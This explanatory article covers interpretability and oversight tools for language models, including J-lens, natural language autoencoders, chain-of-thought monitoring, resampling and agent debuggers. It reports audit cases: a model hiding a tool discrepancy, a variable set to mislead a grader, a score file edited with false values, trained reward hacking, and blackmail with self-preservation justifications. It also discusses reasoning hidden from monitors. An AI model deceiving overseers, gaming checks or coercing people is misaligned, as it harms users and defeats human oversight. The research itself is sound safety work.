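All these directions together account for at most 10% of the variance in an activation. The lens leaves the rest untranslated, though much of it seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. This is a serious limit on reading a model's whole state, but the translated part matters more than its size suggests. In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item. When they swapped only the part of the concept inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of its variance, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the part outside, at the same strength, had this effect in 5% of trials. Similar swaps can redirect the model's silent reasoning and its choice of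 rhymes.

### From single words to paragraphs

A J-lens reading consists of single tokens with no grammar to connect them, so a reading that includes "halfway" doesn't show what the model is halfway through. In the basic version, a concept that takes two tokens to write has no entry of its own. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published two months before the J-lens, produce several sentences about one activation.

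Training a model to write such sentences is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no correct examples to train on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) check each description by translating it back into an activation. They start with three copies of the same language model. The target stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to produce the original activation.

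Both translators are ordinary language models with small changes. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents it at the first layer, with a scaled copy of the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through the model in most of the experiments. It reads the description, and a learned map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

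With $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the description, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h_\ell).$$

The researchers convert this into a score, the fraction of variance explained. With $\bar{h}_\ell$ for the average activation, it is

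$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell \rVert^2\right]}.$$

A reconstructor that guesses the average activation every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This training brings the score to about 0.3–0.4.

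The main training then uses activations without any sample answers. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because its output is a series of discrete word choices, which don't have derivatives. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. By the end of training, the score is between 0.6 and 0.8.

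The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In principle, training could produce a private code between the two models, and in early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Training also made the descriptions better at recovering facts that the researchers knew from the context, though one of these scores rose only from 83% to 86%. The descriptions still contain false statements at a substantial rate, which training didn't reduce.

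Another group of methods trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues call this model an activation oracle. It receives an activation together with a question such as "What language is this text in?" and trains on examples where the researchers know the answer. For instance, if an earlier instruction told the model being inspected to discuss quantum mechanics, a question about the topic has a correct reply. This gives the person asking more control, but the oracle can train only on things that researchers already know how to check, and it has to generalize from those to everything else.

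The question can also hint at the answer. If an investigator asks whether the model takes the user to be Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected theme in its output is stronger evidence about the activation. The same researchers also tried turning verbalizers into oracles. These did better than oracles with no earlier training on activations, but earlier training that takes less compute, in which the model learns to reproduce the text just before the activation, often worked as well.

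### What auditors read in the middle of tasks

Anthropic used NLAs in the safety audits of two models before release. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one case, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

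A record of the agent loop shows that the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491. It doesn't show whether the model overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or decided to hide it. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before the tool ran, and went back to that figure when it wrote the reply. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

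They then checked the first part with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before any tool call. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result, but it had less influence on the final answer. This supports the account of where 491 came from. The claim about deception is less certain because it depends on the NLA and on where in the text the word appeared.

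The second case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's instructions for a task ruled out macros. It wrote a script that used one and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true at the top. Nothing in its visible output explained why. The NLA descriptions at that point characterized the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

The researchers used a toy version with Opus 4.6 to test whether such descriptions reflect something the model uses. They asked it for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the NLA descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation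 at a single token of the instructions. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had a weaker effect. The edit didn't mention choosing odd numbers, so the description had apparently captured something that came before the choice. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behavior, and the result doesn't seem to carry over to Anthropic's public service.

An NLA may be most useful to an investigator who doesn't know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to the user as a native speaker of that language, often well before the model wrote any of it. In the Russian case, these references began before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. The researchers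 suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

The J-lens has also been useful in audits. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "realistic" was active over the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably indicates that the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible. But single words can be interpreted in other ways, and "manipulation" is also an ordinary term for changing data. A paragraph from an NLA would be more specific but could also contain more invented details.

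In a more controlled test, Anthropic gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to hide this. The auditor had to identify this motive as the cause of several odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers built the NLA from the altered model's own weights, which gave it an advantage. An auditor of a real model could also build an NLA this way, but would still miss the motive most of the time.

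All of these readings come from transcripts and were made without halting a model mid-task. NLAs are slow, which is one reason to use them this way. At about 500 tokens per description, covering every token of a 100,000-token coding session would take 50 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything above roughly 10,000 tokens impractical, so auditors have to choose passages that look important. A J-lens reading takes only a few matrix multiplications and could in principle run alongside the model.

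### Attempts on open models

Anthropic released its J-lens code, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has published lenses for dozens of open models. The Gemma lens in *J-Space* is one of these, built from 616 pieces of Wikipedia text. NLAs for several open models are also public, but making a new NLA takes far more computing than making a lens. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed nearly the same design, with a verbalizer and a reconstructor that train each other.

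Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had an advance draft of the J-lens paper and tried to reproduce its results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, each 128 tokens long, because the paper's tests showed that even 10 prompts work almost as well. On a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, computing a lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight GPUs.

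The main findings held up in Qwen, but less cleanly. Swapping concepts changed Qwen's reports only weakly. Qwen was moderately successful at bringing a concept into the J-space on request, and the tests on several languages and on typing errors worked. The middle band of layers also appeared, but it seemed to be two or three overlapping bands. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model, and we can't tell from one attempt whether the cause is one of these or a real limit of the method.

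He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends using it to suggest explanations of a model's behavior and using other methods to confirm them. He notes that in Anthropic's tests with an AI auditor, the J-lens matched NLAs in some cases but did much worse on language switching and on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. One possible reason is that a single word such as "reward" is too ambiguous to identify that kind of cheating.

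Many tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are Chinese phrases, so a single token in the lens's output can express a concept that would need several tokens in English. The team found four tokens with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence" that became active when Qwen read something ambiguous. In one line of verse that at first looked like prose, these tokens appeared at the line break, and "song" or "poem" followed shortly after.

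The team then pushed the model's activations away from those four directions. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. With the change, it praised the egg's nutritional value. Nanda calls these results preliminary. His team picked the sample replies by hand, and removing the four directions without pushing the other way had little effect.

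## The view that written reasoning is the place to look

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text, often for thousands of tokens, before they answer or act. Anyone with access to that text can stop between two sentences and read how far the model has got, without a hook to capture its activations or a lens or verbalizer to turn them into words.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should use models' written reasoning for oversight and take care not to lose it. The group included researchers from the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They proposed an automated monitor that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The operator can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. In earlier tests, models often wrote openly that they were about to cheat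 or had obeyed instructions planted on a web page, for example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

A model may write down something so incriminating because the usual training for reasoning models rewards a correct final answer and doesn't grade the reasoning before it. So the reasoning can contain an intention that training would penalize in the answer.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though a penalty on long reasoning could weaken this tendency. Second, models can't solve hard enough tasks without writing out their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the monitors' success so far depends on this tendency and how much on necessity.

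### Why a long calculation needs text

The argument for necessity comes from the way information moves through the network. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and $h_{0,t}$ for the vector that enters the first layer. Each layer computes

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}),$$

so it reads only the layer below, and within a pass information moves only upward. The key-value cache passes results forward to later tokens, but layer $\ell$ is the only layer that reads layer $\ell$'s cache, and everything in that cache comes from the output of layer $\ell-1$. So the cache never sends anything back down. The only route from the top of the network to the bottom runs through the sampler, whose chosen token enters the first layer of the next pass.

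Suppose a model has four layers, and each layer can do one step of arithmetic. The prompt asks the model to start with 3, add 4, double the result, subtract 5, triple it, add 1 and divide by 4. At the last token of the prompt, the four layers compute 7, 14, 9 and 27 in order. No layers are left for the last two steps, which would give 28 and 7.

If the model now writes filler words such as "so", later passes get no further, no matter how many it writes. The fourth layer can look up the 9 that the third layer produced earlier and turn it into 27 again, but no layer can look up the 27, because there is no layer above the fourth. If the model writes "27" instead, the number enters the next pass at the first layer, which adds 1. The second layer divides by 4, and the model can answer. With $L$ layers and one step per layer, a model must write at least $\lceil n/L \rceil - 1$ intermediate results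 to complete a chain of $n$ steps that must happen in order, which is one in this case.

This sum has a shortcut. Doubling a number and then subtracting 5 can be merged into the single rule $2x - 5$. A network that merged neighboring steps in pairs, all at the same time, and then merged the results could finish within four layers. The argument therefore holds only for calculations that can't be rearranged into a shorter chain.

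In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this precise by counting the operations on a network's longest path between two points that a person can read, such as two tokens. They first break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each, arranged in the shallowest way that still computes the same function. Finding the shallowest arrangement is rarely feasible, but any arrangement that works gives an upper limit. For the Gemma 3 models, the limit is 4,490 operations for the version with a billion weights and 11,662, about 2.6 times as many, for the one with 27 billion.

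Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations, so their counts don't compare directly with these. For a standard network with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, their estimate is

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17).$$

For Llama-3.1-8B in a coding session of 100,000 tokens, this depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. It would still be 2,400 for a text a hundred times shorter. Most of these operations add up long rows of numbers, so the model can do far fewer than 2,624 steps of reasoning in one pass. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly over the years because developers have mostly lengthened the reasoning instead of deepening the network.

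The argument does not cover reasoning short enough to fit inside one forward pass, which needs no text, and Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning. A model could also write out the harmless part of a long chain of reasoning while the part that would reveal a problem stays in its activations. Nor does the argument apply to models that can reason at length without text.

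The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. A thousand tokens from Llama's vocabulary can carry 17,000 bits of information, enough for a private code, even though one token carries at most 17 bits, compared with 65,536 for the residual stream at one position. Korbak and colleagues expect words to keep their ordinary meanings because models first learn to use them by predicting human writing, but they warn that much heavier training on correct answers could erode this. Depth measures can't detect such a change. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count garbled reasoning as readable if the model started from ordinary language, because they want a number that developers can calculate before training. They recommend using this number as a supplement to direct tests of the text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did substantially worse on such tests than its predecessors.

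### Forcing an early answer

To find out which sentences of the reasoning an answer depends on, researchers cut the text off at a chosen sentence and run the model again from there, using the text up to that point as the checkpoint. Just reading the text up to a pause doesn't show which sentences matter to the answer.

The older way to do this, used by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, is to demand an answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that stops the model after each sentence, appends the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and lets the model fill in the rest, repeating this 100 times per sentence. If the answers change from one stopping point to the next, the sentence between them has had an effect.

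In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three newer open models give an answer after each sentence of their reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. The models usually settled on an answer abruptly. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest one-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the largest jump came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. It came 43–68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of problems, and only 13–23% for a Gemma 4 model. These figures exclude problems that the model could solve without written reasoning.

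Much of the text after the jump looks like hesitation or checking, but it rarely affected the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer in 95% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the result without influencing it. That may be too strong, because a real check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, just as a check for show does. If a check did change the answer, the jump to the final answer would come after it, and the researchers would count the check as useful reasoning.

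*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) combines forced answers into one score per chain of reasoning. The score is based on how much the model's probability for the answer at each possible cutoff differs from its probability after the full reasoning, averaged over all cutoffs. A score of zero means the model would have been just as likely to give the answer from the question alone.

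Forced answers can miss the importance of a step that only later leads to the right answer. Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially heading for 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to 19. But an answer forced right after that sentence is still wrong, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

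### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Resampling lets the model finish. Bogdan and colleagues cut the text just before a sentence $S$ and let the model continue to the end 100 times, which gives them 100 replacement sentences $T$ with 100 final answers $A'$. They then cut just after $S$ and do the same, which gives the answers $A$. Sometimes the replacement says the same thing in other words, so they keep only those that differ enough in meaning. The importance of the sentence is the distance between the two sets of answers:

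$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hard geometry problem. Well into its reasoning, the model wrote that the coordinates it had given point A might be wrong, and it found a sign error. The researchers ran about 50 continuations from just after this step and about 50 from just before it, with the model writing something else in its place. About 94% of the continuations that kept the step reached the correct answer, compared with about 52% of those that replaced it.

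This step improved the model's chances at that moment by 42 percentage points. With 50 runs on each side, the margin of error is about 15 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The 52% success rate also shows that the model often recovered by another route. The 42-point difference may understate the step's importance, since Du and colleagues don't filter out replacements with the same meaning as the original step. If a fifth of the replacements had found the same wrong sign and gone on to succeed 94% of the time, the success rate without the discovery would be about 42%.

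A small difference doesn't prove that a step is unnecessary. If a model always works out a certain sum, cutting the text off before that sum changes nothing, because the model works it out again. Du and colleagues make this point. It also limits their finding that longer reasoning helps mainly by producing more responses that are likely to succeed from the first step. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but each of those continuations still contained a full chain of written reasoning, so the model may have needed the text every time.

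Bogdan and colleagues applied their method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The most important sentences made plans or expressed doubt, often by going back on an earlier step. Calculations had ranked highest under the forced-answer method, but many of them follow almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan. The same pattern appeared in a smaller model. But when Du and colleagues tested a reasoning model with 1.7 billion weights, calculations mattered about as often as doubts in correct answers, so the ranking may not hold for every model.

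The method takes a lot of compute. An average attempt had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, each half as long as the original on average, examining one attempt takes roughly 30 million tokens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead estimate how each piece of the reasoning affects the probability of the existing text after it. This requires no continuations, and the number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of pieces.

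### Reasons that a model gives for its actions

Resampling can also test whether a stated motive affected a model's behavior. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a scenario from earlier research in which models threaten to expose an employee's affair, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

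When a sentence was removed, the model often wrote the same idea again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, sooner than any other kind. Removing them also hardly affected the decision, with a divergence of 0.001–0.003. A divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change in probability from 50% to about 54%, while the geometry step comes to about 0.69 on the same scale. Plans had more influence on whether the model carried out the blackmail.

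Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to justifications than to causes. Their experiment shows that the written sentences had little effect, but it can't rule out a motive that the model never needed to write down, because removing a sentence leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. They also found that a hint the model never mentions can still slightly bias sentence after sentence of its reasoning.

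They also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had little effect, and models often ignored them. The researchers then had the model generate many possible sentences at that point and chose one with the meaning they wanted. This worked much better and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Someone who pauses a model and types in a correction may therefore wrongly conclude that the written reasoning has no influence.

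A monitor can't run 100 continuations at every sentence, so it has to judge importance by reading. In an earlier sentence of the geometry problem, the model also wondered whether it had made an error, but that sentence didn't change its chances at all, even though the two look equally important. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the best one scored about one-ninth of the maximum that the noise in the data allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on wrong answers, but only 10–20% on correct ones. This is less of a problem for a monitor that looks for an open statement of bad intent, since it doesn't have to know which step settled the answer.

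### When users see only a summary

All of these experiments used open models, where a researcher can cut the reasoning at any sentence and have the model continue from there. Several commercial providers show users only a summary of the reasoning. One sentence of the summary may cover a page of calculation and leave out the doubt that changed the result. An outside reader also can't resample from that sentence, because the model didn't write it and would continue differently from it than from its own reasoning.

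The provider's own monitor can still read the full text, so summaries mainly affect users and independent researchers. Korbak and colleagues considered asking developers to show the full reasoning, which would let users notice and report problems. But they feared this would push companies to train the reasoning to look safe, for legal reasons or to protect their reputations, making it less informative about what the model was doing. They made no recommendation.

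## The view that an agent should be stopped between actions

Builders of agent debuggers think the right place to stop an agent is after it requests an action and before the action happens, because the state is already in text that a person can read, and the person can still change or refuse what comes next. A provider can replace a model's reasoning with a summary, but it has to deliver the model's requests for action word for word. To change a file, for example, a coding agent's program needs the exact file name and new text. So whoever runs the agent program can read every requested action before it happens, even with a closed model.

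Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, argue that a debugger for agents should step from one message or tool call to the next rather than line by line through the code. A developer could attach a conventional debugger to the agent program, but it would step through details such as how the program contacts a remote model and show little about why the agent searched for a file, edited it and then edited it again. In an agent, prompts determine much of what algorithms determine in ordinary software, and the sequence of tool calls takes the place of control flow.

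### Nine checkpoints for one repair job

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, saves an agent's state in this way. A developer describes the agent as a graph, in which each node is a piece of code and the connections determine which node runs next. In a 2025 tutorial, LangChain builds the agent loop from two nodes. One calls the model, and the other runs any tools the model requests.

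LangGraph divides a run into "super-steps". In each one, every node that is due runs to completion, in parallel if there are several. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the framework ends each super-step by saving a checkpoint, which contains the messages so far, any other values the developer chose to keep, the names of the nodes due next and a pointer to the previous checkpoint.

In the repair job on auth.ts, the model replies four times and the tools run three times. With an empty checkpoint at the start and another for the user's request, that makes nine:

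| Checkpoint | Latest addition to the state | Node due next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Start |
| 2 | The request to fix the tests | Model |
| 3 | A call to run the tests | Tools |
| 4 | Three failures | Model |
| 5 | Calls to read auth.ts and the test file | Tools |
| 6 | The contents of both files | Model |
| 7 | Calls to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests | Tools |
| 8 | The edit's result and three passes | Model |
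| 9 | A sentence reporting the fix | None |

A cautious user would care about checkpoint 7, because the state already contains the proposed edit but auth.ts hasn't changed. LangGraph saves no checkpoint between the edit and the second test run, because the model requested both in one reply and the tools node handles them in one super-step. LangGraph can resume only from a boundary between super-steps, so to stop between the two, a developer would have to give each call its own super-step.

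These checkpoints are small, even though LangGraph by default writes the full state every time. If a run has 50 super-steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the last checkpoint contains 100,000 tokens and all 50 together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million. At about four bytes of text per token, that is roughly 10 MB, far less than one copy of the key-value cache.

Developers can also choose when LangGraph writes the checkpoints. It can finish writing each one before the next step begins, which is safest but slowest, or write it while the next step runs, which risks losing the checkpoint in a crash. In the fastest mode, it writes only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash in the middle loses everything since the run began.

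### Interrupting, editing and forking

A checkpoint alone doesn't make the agent wait for anyone. To make it wait, the developer calls the `interrupt` function, for example inside the tool that edits files, just before the line that writes to the disk. According to LangChain, the function raises an exception that stops the node. The framework saves the state and passes the person in charge a message, which in the repair job would contain the file name and the proposed change. It then waits, for days if necessary. When the person responds, the agent program starts the graph again from the saved state, and `interrupt` returns the response. The tool can then make the edit, make a corrected version of it or cancel it.

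When LangGraph resumes after an interrupt, it runs the whole node again from its beginning, whereas a program paused at a breakpoint continues from the line where it stopped. If the tool had added an entry to a change log before asking for approval, it would add a second entry when the person approved. LangChain therefore advises developers to put lasting effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. It also advises them to check outside conditions again after a long pause. If a colleague rewrites part of auth.ts over the weekend, an edit proposed on Friday may no longer fit on Monday.

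The user can also return to an earlier checkpoint. LangChain's *Use time travel* distinguishes a replay, which reruns the later steps from an unchanged state, from a fork, which changes the state first. Suppose the user dislikes the finished repair. They return to checkpoint 6, where the model has read both files but hasn't proposed anything, and add an instruction to keep the fix to a single function. LangGraph saves the edited state as a new checkpoint branching from checkpoint 6 and keeps checkpoints 7 to 9 as a record of the original run. The model then runs from the edited state and may propose a different change. LangChain's *Time travel* recommends this for finding where an error began and for trying other solutions.

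### Restoring more than the conversation

Returning to checkpoint 6 restores only the conversation, so the edits to auth.ts remain. Coding tools handle this in several ways, but none is complete.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had a rewind command since September 2025. It saves the code before each of Claude's edits, and the user can return the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. Rewinding the code would undo the repair to auth.ts. But in the version Anthropic announced, rewinding covered only Claude's own edits, so if Claude had deleted the file with a shell command, it would have stayed deleted. Anthropic recommended using rewind alongside version control.

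Hutter and Pradel's debugger, AgentStepper, turns the agent's working folder into a repository for Git, a program that records successive versions of files, and saves a version after every tool call. These versions include changes that shell commands make to files in that folder, but not packages installed elsewhere on the machine or the memory of running programs. AgentStepper uses the versions mainly to show a developer what each call changed.

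A snapshot of the whole sandbox, like the ones DeltaBox takes, also includes the running programs, but restoring it can't undo anything outside the sandbox. The conversation is saved separately, so the agent program has to pair each snapshot with a conversation checkpoint from the same moment.

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, chose not to restore an agent's full state. An exact copy of their web-browsing agent's state would include every script running on the current page, and arguably the state of the website's servers. Their debugger saves only the page's address and scroll position. They call this "good enough" because the agent looks at its surroundings again before it continues. This is reasonable for reading a page of baseball statistics, but it would work badly on a half-completed order form, where the address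 might stay the same while everything the agent had typed disappeared.

### Stepping through a team of agents

Epperson and colleagues began by interviewing five developers at Microsoft who build teams of agents. The agents often exchanged 50 to 100 or more messages per task, which the developers typically saved to one text file and read afterwards. To test a fix, they had to restart the task and wait for the agents to reach the point where things had gone wrong, though the agents might not behave the same way again. The developers wanted breakpoints and a way to return to the last moment when the work was still on track.

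The resulting tool, AGDebugger, sends all messages between agents through one central queue. The user can let the queue run or release one message at a time. Before an agent processes a message, the tool saves the state of every agent. If the user later edits that message, AGDebugger restores agents to their saved states, puts the edited message back in the queue and starts a new session next to the old one, so the user can compare the two.

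Epperson and colleagues tried it on a team of five agents that had failed two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One question was how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 regular season. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer. Six participants looked for the errors, once with the full tool and once with a version that couldn't reset the agents. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. The participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything.

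Eight other participants received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. Only two succeeded, although the group rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5. Most of the group's edits made an instruction more specific. For example, one participant changed a request to find the player with the most walks into one to sort the table by walks and use the first row.

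Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the conversation. After a late edit, the agents are still influenced by everything they have already written. Participants often couldn't tell whether a late edit had made any difference, since the model's replies vary from run to run anyway. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times, which is the resampling method from research on written reasoning. It would be slow here because the agents would have to browse the web again each time.

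### Twelve people and a debugger

AgentStepper works with a single agent and displays its run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent program and the model, the other between the agent program and its tools. It can stop the run before and after each model request and tool call, and at any stop the developer can rewrite the prompt, reply, call or result. Hutter and Pradel added it to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. This was enough because agent programs usually send all their model requests and tool calls through a few functions.

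The researchers then recruited twelve students and doctoral candidates in computer science. Six used AgentStepper and six read the raw logs in a code editor. In one task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about an agent that had become stuck repeating the same edit. The group with the logs scored 64% and the group with AgentStepper scored 67%, so the debugger barely improved their understanding of the run.

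In the other two tasks, participants had to find a bug in the agent program that had made a run fail. They succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts (17%) with logs and in 6 of 10 (60%) with AgentStepper. Hutter and Pradel excluded one participant who already knew the agents. Average frustration across the three tasks was 5.4 out of 7 with logs and 2.4 with AgentStepper.

One of the bugs may explain why the results differed so much. An agent called RepairAgent proposed a change to a Java library, and its tool reported success, but a fault in the agent program kept the file from changing. The log contained the success message, but AgentStepper also compares the files before and after every call, so its users could see that nothing had changed. The 14 questions were mostly about things already in the log, which may be why the debugger helped so little with them.

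Hutter and Pradel call the difference on both bug tasks statistically significant, but the samples were small. On each task, one of six attempts succeeded without the tool and three of five succeeded with it. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favor would appear about one time in five. Combining the tasks lowers this to about one in twenty, if we treat two attempts by the same person as independent. The participants also worked with recorded runs that the experimenters had loaded into the tool, so the study tested a better way of displaying a record. It didn't test whether stopping a live agent or editing its messages helps.

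The length of agent runs is a problem for any such display. Hutter and Pradel cite research in which the average run ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a run of 23,000 tokens takes a little over an hour to read and one of 1.2 million takes 60 hours. Stepping through a run doesn't reduce the reading, and an agent that goes through 40 cycles of model request and tool call passes 160 of AgentStepper's default breakpoints. The tool therefore has a language model summarize each event in one sentence. This makes a run easier to skim, but the developer has to trust the summary or open the full message to check it.

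### A message in transit

AGDebugger and LangGraph can save the state of several agents because they control when each one runs. Independent agents are harder to capture. Suppose a planning agent and a coding agent run on separate machines, and a tool saves the planner's state at 12:00:00 and the coder's at 12:00:02. Between the two saves, the planner asks the coder to edit auth.ts, and the coder receives the request. When the tool restores both agents, the coder has the request but the planner has no record of sending it. The planner sends it again, and the coder may make the edit twice.

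If the tool saves the coder first, the restored planner may be waiting for an answer to a request that the restored coder never received. Perfectly synchronized clocks wouldn't solve this, because the request might be on the network when both machines save, and neither saved state would then contain it as a message still to be delivered.

A snapshot $S$ of several programs is consistent if it never includes the arrival of a message without its departure. For every message $m$,

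$$\text{receive}(m) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{send}(m) \in S.$$

It must also contain every message sent but not yet received, so the system can deliver those messages after a restart.

*Distributed Snapshots* (1985), by the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport, describes a way to record the combined state of several connected programs without stopping their work. The method needs no shared clock, but it assumes that messages on each connection arrive in the order they were sent and that none get lost. Any program can begin by saving its own state and immediately sending a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing connections. A program that receives a marker for the first time saves its own state and sends markers on all its outgoing connections before it sends anything else. After saving, each program also records the messages that were in transit, which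 are the ordinary messages that arrive on each connection before the marker does.

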